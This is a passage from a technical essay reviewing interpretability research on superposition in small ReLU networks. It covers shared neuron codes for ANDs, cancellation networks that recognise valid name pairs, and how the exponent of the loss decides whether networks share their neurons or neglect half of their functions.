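When the number of ANDs (k) equals the number of neurons (d), the limit is m/16, where m is the number of inputs. With the study's 32 inputs, this is 2 at every width, so the formula gives the observed onset if the networks need codes of about two neurons to be accurate. With 64 inputs, the formula would give a later onset, because an average code of two neurons would fit until there were twice as many ANDs as neurons. Repeating the study with a different number of inputs would therefore be a good test.

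The comparison with random signs fits this explanation less well. At k = 32 the limit is twice the chance level, which leaves room for training to add codes. At k = 64 the limit equals the chance level, so trained networks should have no more codes than random ones, but they had more. In another series with 64 ANDs and 4 to 128 neurons, 4P codes were about twice as common as expected by chance in the smallest networks and almost 1.7 times as common with 128 neurons.

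So the trained networks exceeded the "limit" by a factor of 1.7 to 2, assuming half of their weights were positive. They could do this because the derivation assumes that each positive weight is used for only one AND. With 64 four-input ANDs and 32 inputs, each input belongs to eight ANDs on average, so one positive weight can be part of several codes. If no two ANDs shared an input, a neuron with 16 positive weights could carry only four ANDs. At the measured frequencies, each positive witness carried about seven or eight.

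A neuron with only positive weights would carry all 64 ANDs, but it would be useless because it would respond to any four true inputs. When ANDs share inputs, the growing number of false alarms limits the codes, and the packing formula doesn't measure false alarms. The formula is an upper limit only when the ANDs have separate inputs (at most eight ANDs in this study) and half of the weights are positive.

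Red Hat nevertheless describes the networks as essentially reaching the limit but being unable to exceed it. *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, a later paper whose abstract nearly matches Adler and colleagues', goes further, saying the approach can "exactly quantify and explain" how a network's size determines what it can compute. "Exactly" seems too strong when trained networks exceed the formula's limit by a factor of nearly two, though the formula is still useful for estimating how many codes a layer will hold.

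The pattern on negative witnesses is weaker evidence. With 128 neurons, 3N1P codes appeared in about 29% of the possible places, only 1.16 times the 25% expected by chance. A mild preference for mixed signs could produce an excess this small.

The codes seem to be related to accuracy. As the networks got wider, the error fell roughly in step with the growth in the number of codes. Extra neurons could cause both changes, though, so the correlation isn't strong evidence by itself. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) provides a somewhat better comparison, using new networks with the same two kinds of code. It compares 32-neuron networks that have all their input weights with 32-neuron networks that have a random half of those weights fixed at zero.

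| Network | Nonzero input weights | Accuracy | Codes | Codes per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons | 256 | 70.7% | 46.3 | 2.9 |
| 32 neurons, half the weights removed | 256 | 73.6% | 97.8 | 3.1 |
| 32 neurons | 512 | 77.1% | 105.5 | 3.3 |

Each neuron carries about three codes in all three cases. This fits the idea that a neuron can hold only a limited number, and Bebchuk and Shavit also found that training drops promising codes more often on crowded neurons. But the number of codes predicts accuracy only loosely. The second network has more than twice as many codes as the first but is only three percentage points more accurate, while the third has just eight more codes than the second and improves by more than three points.

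### Is this computation in superposition?

Adler and colleagues write that they did not "really achieve" superposition in their scaling runs, because the networks became inaccurate before they computed more ANDs than they had neurons. Where the networks worked well, each AND could have had its own neuron.

The smallest networks in the 64-AND series cannot have computed every AND through a complete code. With four neurons, two of them positive witnesses, codes at twice the chance level would average a quarter of a neuron per AND. At least three quarters of the ANDs would then have no neuron with all four weights positive. Such a network may still use incomplete codes, but it looks more like a partial solution than a superposed one.

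Sharing neurons among ANDs may still be more accurate than giving each neuron one AND and ignoring the rest. Kong and colleagues report accuracies for eight neurons and a growing number of four-input ANDs, which allow a rough comparison. Suppose eight neurons each detect one AND perfectly, and the network answers "false" whenever none of them is active. It gets every false example right, along with the true examples in which at least one of its eight ANDs is satisfied.

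| ANDs | Trained network | Eight dedicated neurons (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86.8% | 100% |
| 8 | 80.6% | 100% |
| 16 | 79.2% | 76% |
| 32 | 76.6% | 65% |

When there are enough neurons for each AND to have its own, the trained network is much less accurate than one that dedicates a neuron to each AND. With four ANDs per neuron, the trained network is clearly better, and its accuracy is only slightly lower than with one AND per neuron. So sharing does let a few neurons carry some information about many ANDs, which is the main idea behind superposition. Part of the advantage could instead come from how the false examples were generated. They may have slightly fewer true inputs on average, and a network could exploit that without computing any ANDs.

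Even taken at face value, 76.6% accuracy is far from a low-error solution. Half of the examples are true, so guessing would get 50%. Because the network has a single output, its accuracy also doesn't show which ANDs it computes. A network that computes all 32 ANDs unreliably could have the same accuracy as one that computes half of them well. Measuring the error separately for each AND, on examples where only that AND is true, would distinguish the two.

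### ANDs of two inputs

These counts are all for ANDs of four inputs, while the universal-AND task uses ANDs of two. Adler and colleagues say that many more ANDs fit when each has only two inputs, but they give no figures. Their worked two-input example has half as many ANDs as neurons, so it doesn't show whether the number of ANDs can exceed the number of neurons at low error.

The claim is plausible for two reasons. With random signs, both weights of a pair are positive on a quarter of the positive witnesses, while all four weights of a group of four are positive on only a sixteenth, so even an untrained layer has four times as many codes for each two-input AND. Two-input ANDs also work with sparser inputs, which cause less interference, whereas a four-input AND can be true only if at least four inputs are true.

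The packing argument does not imply a large increase, however. Each code now needs two positive weights instead of four, so the limit doubles to dm/(8k). The chance level quadruples to d/8, and with 32 inputs the limit already equals the chance level at k = 32. In the worked example, with 16 inputs, 16 neurons and 8 ANDs, the limit is 4 neurons per AND. The three codes listed earlier have 6, 4 and 5 neurons. They can exceed the limit because at least nine of the 16 neurons are positive witnesses, and the formula assumes only eight. So if two-input ANDs do allow many more functions, it is probably because they produce fewer false alarms for a given number of neurons.

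Newgas's networks compute more two-input ANDs than they have neurons, but they use separate readout weights for each AND, so a neuron can count towards one AND and against another. In a network with only one output, each neuron must count as evidence for "true" on every input or as evidence for "false" on every input, but the output doesn't have to identify which AND is true. It's hard to tell in advance which task should allow more ANDs per neuron, and a count from one doesn't apply to the other.

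One could test this by training single-output networks with, say, 16 neurons on formulas made of up to a few hundred two-input ANDs. This needs no more inputs than the existing study, since 32 inputs give 496 possible pairs. The formulas would have to leave out most of the pairs, though. A formula containing all 496 would be true whenever at least two inputs were true, and a single neuron could compute it by counting the true inputs. More generally, when a network has only one output, a long list of ANDs can be equivalent to a much simpler rule, and the number of ANDs then overstates how much the network has to compute.

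### Several outputs, and ANDs of ORs

Adler and colleagues also trained networks with more than one output. Networks with two outputs were correct 97.30% of the time, and those with three were correct 95.05% of the time. With four outputs, about a third of the answers were wrong.

Additional outputs make it harder to divide the neurons into two groups. Each neuron has a separate readout weight for every output, so it can be a positive witness for one and a negative witness for another. It can serve both outputs well only if its input weights have matching signs within each pair of the first output's formula and opposite signs within each pair of the second's. This becomes harder to arrange with each new output.

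The sudden drop at four outputs could mean that the layer lacks the capacity for them, or that suitable weights exist but training failed to find them. Kong and colleagues' eight-neuron network fell far short of a perfect solution that it could have represented, so a high error after training doesn't establish a limit on what a layer can compute.

Adler and colleagues found codes for formulas in conjunctive normal form as well, which are ANDs of ORs, such as (v₁ OR v₂) AND (v₃ OR v₄). This is less of a change than it may seem. The formula is false exactly when some OR has no true input, so "false" is itself an OR of ANDs:

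(NOT v₁ AND NOT v₂) OR (NOT v₃ AND NOT v₄)

A neuron can detect the first of these with ReLU(1 − v₁ − v₂), which is 1 only if both inputs are false. The same kind of code therefore works if the signs of the weights and the vote are reversed.

The inputs can't be as sparse, however. With eight ORs that have no inputs in common, at least eight inputs must be true for the formula to be true, so inputs with two to six true values, as in the first example, would always make it false. Codes for such formulas show that shared codes are not unique to ORs of ANDs, but they provide little evidence about how well a network can share neurons when few of its inputs are true.

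## Recognising valid pairs by cancellation instead of sharing

A network with one yes/no output can check a list of ANDs without giving any of them a code. Two researchers came across this in 2026 when they trained a six-neuron network to recognise the names of eight famous athletes. The network has 16 inputs, one for each first name and one for each last name. Exactly one first name and one last name are true at a time. The output should be "valid" for Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning, but not for Peyton Ruth.

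The correct answer is an OR of eight ANDs in which every input variable appears once, like the first formula that Adler and colleagues used. However, this network has six neurons instead of 16. There are only 64 possible inputs, and eight of them are valid, so a network that always output "not valid" would be right 87.5% of the time.

### A hand-built network that counts votes

Before training anything, the researchers built a solution by hand. Each neuron reads the first and last names of four athletes with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. It outputs 1 if both names in the input are on its list, and 0 otherwise. Each athlete is on three of the six lists. The readout adds up the neurons' outputs and subtracts 2.5, so a combination counts as valid only if three neurons output 1.

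The lists amount to giving each athlete a three-digit binary number. Each digit has two neurons, one listing the athletes with a 1 and the other listing those with a 0. The number of votes is therefore the number of digits on which the first name and the last name agree.

| Input | Code of first name | Code of last name | Votes | Votes − 2.5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 101 | 101 | 3 | 0.5 | valid |
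| Peyton Ruth | 101 | 111 | 2 | −0.5 | not valid |
| Babe Jordan | 111 | 000 | 0 | −2.5 | not valid |

Near misses like Peyton Ruth are common: 24 of the 56 invalid combinations get two votes.

Each extra digit requires two more neurons and doubles the number of athletes, so n pairs need 2·log₂ n neurons. Four pairs need four neurons, the same as with one dedicated neuron per pair, but 64 pairs need only 12.

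### What the trained network did

The researchers chose six neurons because they expected few solutions other than voting to fit in that number. A couple of the trained neurons did vote for valid pairs as predicted. Unexpectedly, others worked in twos and voted against invalid combinations.

These neurons give every first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score. One neuron computes ReLU(sum of the two scores) and its partner computes ReLU(−sum). The scores of a valid pair sum to zero, so neither neuron fires. Any other combination has a nonzero sum, so exactly one neuron fires, and it lowers the output because both neurons have negative readout weights.

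Suppose Babe, Peyton and Michael have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and Ruth, Manning and Jordan have −1, −2 and −3. The readout starts at ½ and subtracts both neurons:

| Input | Sum of scores | ReLU(sum) | ReLU(−sum) | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | valid |
| Peyton Manning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | valid |
| Peyton Ruth | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | not valid |
| Babe Jordan | −2 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 | not valid |

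The negative witnesses in Adler and colleagues' networks also had weights of opposite sign on paired inputs, but they supplemented a set of shared codes. Here the cancelling neurons can recognise valid pairs without shared codes.

A similar mixture appears in networks that learn to compare two vectors. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks to decide whether two vectors were the same. Neurons with positive readout weights learned matching weights on the two vectors, and neurons with negative readout weights learned opposite ones. For a simplified version with squared activations, where half of the readout weights are fixed as positive and half as negative, they prove that this arrangement separates the two classes best.

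The mixture in the name network may therefore come from its initialisation. A neuron that starts with a positive readout weight can help only by raising the output for valid pairs, unless training reverses the sign. If the six readout weights started with mixed signs, as they would under most standard initialisations, both kinds of neuron could remain after training even though the task doesn't need both.

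Tong and Pehlevan's hand-built solution supports this. It always recognises identical vectors, and it recognises different ones with probability (2/π)·arctan ρ, where ρ is the weight of the cancelling neurons relative to the others. This is only 50% at ρ = 1 but 94% at ρ = 10, so the cancelling neurons should outweigh the others. The other neurons mainly keep the output positive when the vectors match. A constant in the readout could do this instead, but their network has no biases.

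### Two neurons for any number of pairs

The researchers then built a network with only two cancelling neurons. Its output is ½ minus the size of the mismatch, and adding an athlete only requires a new score. In principle, the same two neurons can handle any number of pairs.

One neuron would not be enough, because the answer would depend only on whether a single weighted sum was above a cut-off. The sums for Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning add up to the same total as the sums for Babe Manning and Peyton Ruth, so if both valid pairs are above the cut-off, at least one of the invalid pairs must be too.

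The reduction from six neurons to two comes entirely from the precision of the scores. If the scores are instead the digits of the athletes' binary codes, and each digit has its own two cancelling neurons, eight athletes need six neurons, as many as with voting. The total mismatch is then always three minus the number of votes. The two methods are therefore the same test when scores can take only two values.

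With q possible scores instead of two, n athletes need 2·log_q n cancelling neurons, rounded up to a whole number of neuron pairs. For 64 athletes:

| Possible scores | Neurons |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 64 | 2 |

Shi and colleagues give a general form of this limit. If k numbers each lie between −R and R, and values closer together than δ are indistinguishable, the numbers can encode at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵏ different messages. Two cancelling neurons compare a single number, so k = 1. If a thousand athletes had different scores between −1 and 1, the closest two scores would be at most about 0.002 apart. Two neurons suffice for any list only if precision is unlimited, because the limit then disappears.

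### Finding the solution and keeping it

Training reliably found the two-neuron solution when the neurons had negative starting values. Otherwise it tended to get stuck and needed an aggressive learning-rate schedule or the randomness of training on small batches. The researchers give no success rates. They used LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. Cancellation still works with it, since a sum of zero gives zero in both neurons.

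If the negative starting values were the readout weights', this fits the explanation for the mixture. Both neurons need negative readout weights to lower the output for invalid combinations, and with random signs both would start negative only a quarter of the time.

The researchers also added random noise to every learned parameter, in proportion to its size. Noise of about 10% was enough to lower accuracy, but the network returned to the perfect solution after more training. With more noise, recovery became increasingly hard. They call the solution relatively stable, which is fair only if it means that further training can restore the solution, since 10% noise does lower accuracy at first.

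A rough calculation gives a similar figure for eight athletes and suggests that longer lists would tolerate much less noise. Suppose the scores are one apart and run from −3.5 to 3.5. If both scores in the most extreme pair have independent errors of 10%, their sum is typically off by 0.49, and an error of ½ is enough to reject a valid pair. The table compares cancellation with voting by giving the noise in the input weights at which the typical error on a valid pair reaches ½. For cancellation, it uses the most extreme pair.

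| Pairs | Voting neurons | Noise tolerated by voting | Cancelling neurons | Noise tolerated by cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 20% | 2 | 10% |
| 64 | 12 | 14% | 2 | 1.1% |
| 1,024 | 20 | 11% | 2 | 0.07% |

So the two-neuron network is a reasonable solution for eight pairs but would be fragile for a thousand. Gradient descent would also have to set a thousand scores very precisely, and the experiment doesn't test whether it can.

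### Lists that cancellation cannot handle

The researchers require that no first or last name appear in more than one pair. This is slightly stricter than necessary. A list that contains Michael Jordan can also include Michael Phelps if Phelps gets the same score as Jordan, since both then cancel Michael. But if the list also includes DeAndre Jordan, DeAndre must have the same score as Michael, and the network will also accept DeAndre Phelps. Cancellation can only work if the names fall into groups in which every first name goes with every last name. Most lists that reuse names don't have this form.

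Both hand-built networks also depend on exactly one first name and one last name being true. Suppose Babe, Peyton and Jordan are all true. No valid pair is present, but the scores add up to 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, so the cancelling network outputs "valid". The voting network also wrongly outputs "valid", because three of its neurons fire.

The two networks differ when another name is true alongside a valid pair. If Peyton, Manning and Babe are true, the voting network gets five votes and correctly answers "valid". The cancelling network's scores add up to 1 instead of 0, so it wrongly answers "not valid". Extra names can only add votes, but they can move the cancelling network's sum away from zero. This is a serious weakness for formulas like Adler and colleagues', where up to six inputs were true at once.

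Better scores can prevent accidental cancellation, but they require very high precision. With scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the sum is zero only if every name present has its partner. Checking for a zero sum is then the same as testing whether two binary strings are equal, where one string records which first names are true and the other records which last names are true.

*On Algebraic Constructions of Neural Networks with Small Weights* (Kilic, Sima and Bruck, 2022) studies how to perform this test with small weights. A single linear equation needs weights that grow exponentially with the number of digits. In the doubling scheme, the largest score is 128 for eight pairs and about 10³⁸⁵ for 1,280. Several equations together can perform the test with weights of only −1, 0 and 1. The paper's construction uses four equations for eight digits and 256 for 1,280. A ReLU network would need two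 neurons for each equation, or 512 for 1,280 pairs, so restricting the weights to these three values removes most of the saving in neurons.

Even then, the network would be answering a different question, since an OR of ANDs needs only one complete pair.

### One verdict or many outputs

The two-neuron network handles eight ANDs, or eight thousand, without computing them separately. Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning both leave the two neurons at zero, so any readout must give the same value for both, and an output meant for Babe Ruth alone would be wrong by at least ½ on one of them. The network would be an extreme case of superposition if we counted the ANDs in the formula, but it has only one output, so it computes one function with two neurons.

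For the universal-AND task, which needs a separate value for every pair, one could give each AND its own cancelling neurons, since

v₁ AND v₂ = ½(v₁ + v₂ − |v₁ − v₂|)

However, the absolute value takes two ReLUs, while a dedicated neuron computes the same AND with one. Cancellation therefore saves neurons only when a single test can cover the whole list.

Exact values for the eight athletes require at least eight neurons. The eight correct outputs are linearly independent functions of the input, even after allowing for a constant, and a linear readout of d neurons can produce at most d such functions. A superposed solution uses fewer neurons by accepting some error.

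The voting network can make that trade because each valid pair activates a different set of three neurons. The readout for each athlete's AND adds the votes from that athlete's three neurons, subtracts 1 and divides by 3. The result is ⅔ for the right athlete and at most ⅓ for any other input, so rounding at ½ gives all eight ANDs correctly from six neurons. The values before rounding are inaccurate, with a worst error of ⅓, compared with ¼ for a linear formula on the raw inputs. The same kind of readout for 64 athletes has an error of 0.42.

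The researchers expect voting to matter more in networks that must do more than recognise a person, such as retrieve a fact about them. That seems plausible, but cancellation need not lose the person's identity in a larger model. Many architectures pass a layer's inputs unchanged to later layers, so a later layer could receive both the names and the result of the validity check. It would still need another nonlinear step to turn "valid" and "Babe" into "Babe Ruth", and using one such step for every athlete would bring back the original shortage of neurons.

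The name experiment has only one output, so it can't show what training does when a network must keep several answers separate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network to produce 100 separate outputs, and the functions it learned had overlapping codes. However, each function was a ReLU of a single input, not an AND.

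## Networks that serve half the functions, and the effect of the loss

A network with many outputs and too few neurons can share its neurons among all its functions, or it can compute some functions well and drop the rest. The clearest example comes from a task without ANDs, in which a network with 50 neurons must output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Training on squared error produces a network that computes the ReLU of only half the inputs, while training on a higher power of the error produces one that handles all 100 through overlapping codes.

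### Absolute values with forty neurons

The idea of testing this on a simple function of each input comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of 100 inputs, each either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. An absolute value needs two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the network's 40 neurons could handle only 20 inputs unless inputs shared neurons.

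When 30% or more of the inputs were active, each neuron responded to a single input. At 10%, a few neurons responded to more than one. At 3%, a small group of neurons represented many of the less important inputs, and at 0.1% every neuron responded to many inputs.

The loss gave each input only 0.8 times the weight of the one before, so the top 20 inputs had about 99% of the total weight. A network could remove nearly all of the loss by dedicating its neurons to those inputs. Gradient descent did find shared neurons, but the experiment provides little evidence of how well a network can serve 100 equally important functions.

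Some of the sharing was lopsided. In one arrangement, a neuron reads input A with weight 2 and input B with weight −½, and the readout multiplies its value by ½ for A's output and by 2 for B's. Each output is correct when only its own input is active. But the neuron also adds 4 to B's output when A is 1, and only ¼ to A's output when B is −1. A second neuron pushes B's output below zero whenever A is active, and a ReLU on the output then sets it to 0.

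This repair worked only because every output had its own ReLU, which set negative values to zero. Later experiments used a linear readout, which does not remove negative errors.

### A loss advantage that came from the labels

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the researchers built a network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network had no output ReLUs, and all its inputs mattered equally. A residual connection carried the input past the neurons to the output. The target for each input x was x + ReLU(x), so the residual connection was meant to supply x and the neurons only had to supply ReLU(x).

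The natural baseline gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50. An active input is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, so ignoring it produces an average squared error of 1/6. The 50 inputs with neurons add no error, so the baseline loss is 1/12, or 0.0833, per active input. The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs much alike, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

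Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to the residual connection. The network stored its inputs as random, nearly perpendicular directions in 1,000 dimensions. The residual connection therefore mixed a little of every other active input into each output, and the neurons had to correct for this. In effect, their target was

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs. Its diagonal is zero, and its other entries have a typical size of 1/√1000, or about 0.03.

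With M set to zero, no network trained on sparse inputs beat the baseline. When Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with the mixing term and continued training it on clean labels, its advantage disappeared at once. This makes it unlikely that a better solution for clean labels exists near the mixed one and is merely hard to reach from random weights. The loss fell as they increased the size of M's entries to about 0.03, then rose with larger entries.

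Contaminated labels probably lower the loss because the mixing makes some combinations of inputs matter more than others. With clean labels, all combinations matter equally, and 50 neurons can represent only half of them. With mixing, M adds to the ReLU term for some combinations and partly cancels it for others. The neurons can then represent the 50 largest combinations, and the 50 they drop add less to the loss than before.

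A rough calculation supports this. Suppose one input is active at a time, M is random and symmetric, and the network carries the best 50 combinations for positive inputs and outputs nothing for negative ones. The loss is then lowest, at 0.063, when M's entries have a typical size of 0.028. Both numbers are close to the measured ones. Bhagat and colleagues also found that the directions their neurons read and wrote lay mostly among the top 50 combinations. Weights they built by hand from M alone also beat the baseline, but by less than the trained network did.

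Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs without error bars. However, the central result held up in later experiments with ten random starts, which also found only the half-served solution on clean labels.

### Why sharing cannot win on squared error

The half-served baseline has the lowest possible error when exactly one input is active at a time. Each of the 100 inputs, when positive, produces a fixed pattern of outputs, and the readout builds all the patterns from the same 50 neurons. The patterns therefore span at most 50 dimensions, while the correct patterns span 100. A standard result on approximating matrices then implies that the total squared error over the 100 inputs, each tested alone at size 1, is at least 50. The half-served network has exactly that error, since it makes an error of 1 on each of 50 inputs.

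So no network with 50 neurons and a linear readout can get a loss below 0.0833 on clean labels in this setting, whether or not it shares neurons. Shi and colleagues give the same limit for linear encodings.

Bhagat and colleagues reason that a network computing in superposition should still beat the baseline when M is zero. On very sparse inputs, a network with a linear readout can't, because no lower squared error is possible. Their experiments show that the advantage came from the mixing term, but the lack of an advantage on clean labels isn't evidence that 50 neurons cannot usefully serve 100 functions. The limit didn't apply to the absolute-value network because its output ReLUs made the readout nonlinear.

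The limit is not exact when several inputs are active together. When each input was active at least 20% of the time, the networks of Bhagat and colleagues got below 0.0833 on dense inputs, but they did not compute more functions. They still served about half of the inputs with one neuron each and gave a roughly constant value for the neglected outputs. The best constant lowers the squared error on a neglected output by 7.5% when inputs are active 20% of the time, and by less than 1% when they are active 2% of the time.

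### Raising the exponent

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, so the target was just ReLU(x). Each input was active 2% of the time, so on average two were active at a time. They then trained networks that differed only in the exponent of the loss, which is 2 for squared error.

The standard deviation of the error across inputs, divided by its mean, measures how unevenly a network's errors are spread. A network that computes half of the functions perfectly and is equally wrong on the rest scores 1, while a network with equal errors on all inputs scores 0. Under squared error the score was 0.999. Under losses that raise the error to the power 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046 and varied by at most 0.003 between random starts.

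A higher exponent in the loss penalizes concentrated errors more heavily relative to evenly spread ones. Suppose one network has an error of 1 on half of its outputs and no error on the rest, while another has an error of about 0.71 on every output. Both have a mean squared error of ½. The mean fourth power of the error is ½ for the first network and ¼ for the second, so a fourth-power loss is twice as high for the first.

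The network that serves half the functions had 28 times the fourth-power loss of the trained one, much more than this factor of two. The rest of the gap arises because a shared network also spreads each input's error thinly across many outputs. When one input is active, its own output is a little too low, and small amounts leak into the other 99 outputs.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower limit for this leakage. If every input's own output has the right size, the mean squared leakage into each other output is at least

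(m − d) / (d(m − 1))

For 100 inputs and 50 neurons this is 1/99, which means a typical leakage of about 0.1. The network can reduce the leakage by making all its outputs smaller. If it outputs g times the correct value, the leakage also shrinks by a factor of g, but the active output is then wrong by 1 − g. With an exponent of q, the loss for one active input of size 1 is

(1 − g)^q + 99 · (g/√99)^q

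provided the leakage is equal in all 99 outputs. The table gives the best g for several exponents and compares the resulting loss with that of the half-served network, averaged over served and neglected inputs.

| Exponent | Loss, half served | Best g when shared | Loss, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.058 |
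| 4 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.0056 |

A network that serves half the functions with dedicated neurons has the same squared error as one that shares its neurons evenly across all of them, if interference between inputs that are active together is ignored. That interference probably favors dedicated neurons, because it occurs only in the shared network. With a loss exponent above 2, the shared network has the lower loss, which fits the finding that every higher exponent produced the shared solution.

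The calculation also predicts how much the outputs should shrink. Under the fourth-power loss, the best g is 0.82, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured an average slope of about 0.81 for positive inputs. They too attribute the shrinkage to leakage. The calculation overestimates the advantage over the half-served network, giving a factor of 89 instead of 28. This is unsurprising because real leakage is uneven and the real data often have more than one active input.

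The loss raises errors to the fourth power, so a loss ratio of 28 corresponds to errors only about 2.3 times as large. The shared network should even have the larger total squared error. With a slope of 0.81, its calculated total is 0.69 for one active input, compared with 0.5 for the network that serves half the functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chart far lower squared errors for the shared network, but they measure each function's error only on examples where its own input is positive, which leaves out the leakage into outputs that should be zero.

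The shared network gives a usable answer for every input but also produces many small false signals, so whether it is better depends on which errors matter.

### The codes that training found

Under the fourth-power loss, each input has a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. A positive input activates the neurons in its code, and a negative one activates almost nothing because its large weights push those neurons below zero. The readout is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is roughly the linear map that best undoes them.

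Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activation values onto another input's code, for every pair of inputs with codes of equal length. In every case, which neurons were active determined which output was largest, regardless of their exact values.

The researchers rebuilt the network using only the codes and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the code, another for neurons outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse readout. The rebuilt network's errors are about 3% larger than the trained network's. The researchers also replaced the learned codes with new ones. The designed codes in the table have five neurons each, and in a "balanced" set every neuron belongs to the same number of codes.

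| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to trained |
|---|---|
| Balanced codes, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Learned codes, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Random codes, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Balanced codes, overlaps not reduced | 1.67 |
| Random codes, overlaps not reduced | 1.90 |
| Half served, with a constant for the rest | 26 |
| Half served | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

Random codes stay within a factor of two of the trained loss, or about 17% in error, so the particular codes that training found are not special. Reducing the overlaps between codes does lower the loss, however.

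The three numbers do not explain why the large input weights vary by about 17%. This variation matters, because making the weights equal raises the loss. Neurons that belong to more codes have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the trained network. However, the best weights vary almost as much for balanced codes, where every neuron belongs to the same number of codes.

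The researchers also tested more crowded inputs. With 100 inputs stored in 50 dimensions, the unevenness score rose from 0.03 to 0.20, still far below the 0.999 of the half-served solution. With 1,000 inputs, 500 neurons and 500 dimensions, it was 0.06. These tests are harder than storing 100 inputs in 1,000 dimensions, and the results suggest that the even solution doesn't depend on giving each input its own coordinate. In these runs, the researchers measured only how evenly the errors were spread, so the codes themselves may differ.

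### Four hundred networks and a warning about random codes

The effect of the loss also appears in a much larger set of runs. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks on one family of tasks, with four widths, two ratios of features to neurons and two levels of sparsity. For each network they computed the smallest leakage any linear readout could achieve and divided it by the lower limit given above, so the best possible ratio is 1.

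Networks trained on squared error had ratios between 18.6 and 32.3, while those trained on the fourth power of the error had a ratio of 1.0002. Borobia and colleagues prove that the ratio depends only on how evenly the features share the layer's dimensions. The shares add up to the number of dimensions, d, and the ratio is 1 when they are all equal. For 100 inputs and 50 neurons, a ratio of about 25 could mean that half of the inputs have 98% of a dimension each and the other half only 2%. Networks that neglect many of their inputs would therefore be expected to have high ratios.

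Borobia and colleagues also computed a worst-case limit on how many features can be active while a linear rule with a cut-off can still reliably detect every one of them. Squared-error training brought this limit down to 1. With fourth-power error, it rose from 4.5 in the narrowest networks to 10.5 in the widest, which had 400 neurons. They had predicted 10.8 for that width before training those networks.

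A ratio near 1 shows that the fourth-power networks neglected none of their inputs, but not that training found a clever arrangement. Seven random codes had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005, because random directions share the dimensions almost evenly without any training. On the worst-case limit, the trained networks did better than an untrained code, but their advantage shrank from 42% to 18% as the networks got wider. This agrees with the small disadvantage of random codes in the ReLU network, and with Newgas's finding that training the first layer improved the loss only by a constant factor.

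### Shared codes from a different loss

Training can produce shared codes even when the loss is not a power of the error. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, used a task modelled on the last step of a language model. The input is a sum of vectors for a few tokens (units of text), each multiplied by a random positive number. The network has one ReLU layer and must assign equal probability to those tokens and none to the rest of the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions the network uses to store the tokens.

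The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It grows without limit as the probability given to a token that is present approaches zero. A network that ignored half of the vocabulary would therefore have a very high loss. The divergence penalizes this at least as strongly as a high exponent does.

The trained input weights formed two groups, which gave each token a random-looking code. The readout used the same codes. Gibson compares the network to a Bloom filter, a way of storing a set in a row of switches. Each item is assigned several switches, which are turned on when the item is added, and an item counts as present if all its switches are on. A Bloom filter never misses an item in the set, but it occasionally accepts one that isn't, because other items have turned on all of that item's switches.

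The trained network made the same kind of mistake. On most inputs it gave nearly equal probabilities to the correct tokens. Occasionally the correct tokens' codes together included every neuron in another token's code, and the network gave that token a similar probability. It also gave some probability to tokens with all but one of their neurons included.

In a Bloom filter, false matches quickly become rare as codes get longer. If half of the switches are on, a random code of ten switches is fully covered about one time in a thousand. The errors are therefore usually tiny and occasionally large, whereas the compressed ReLU network has some leakage whenever an input is positive. Overlap also has a different effect. When the tokens present share many neurons, they cover fewer neurons in total, which makes false matches less likely.

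Gibson could not fully explain why the probabilities are so nearly equal. Comparing functions with neurons is also harder in this task because the step that turns scores into probabilities is nonlinear and acts on every token. Like the output ReLUs in the absolute-value network, that step can suppress small leaks that a linear readout would leave in place.

### What carries over to ANDs

The balance between neglect and leakage carries over most directly. On the universal-AND task, a network with 1,000 neurons could compute 1,000 of the 4,950 ANDs exactly and output "false" for the rest. The table compares this partial solution with the always-false network and the dense circuit that Newgas found. The first and last columns give the total over all 4,950 outputs for an average input, and the middle column gives the mean squared error with Newgas's reweighting. All the figures are rough calculations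 using Newgas's example weights and three true inputs.

| Network | Squared error, unweighted | Squared error, reweighted | Fourth power, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always false | 3 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 1,000 ANDs exact, the rest false | 2.4 | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| Dense circuit | 68 | 0.005 | 2.9 |
| Dense circuit, outputs halved | 18 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

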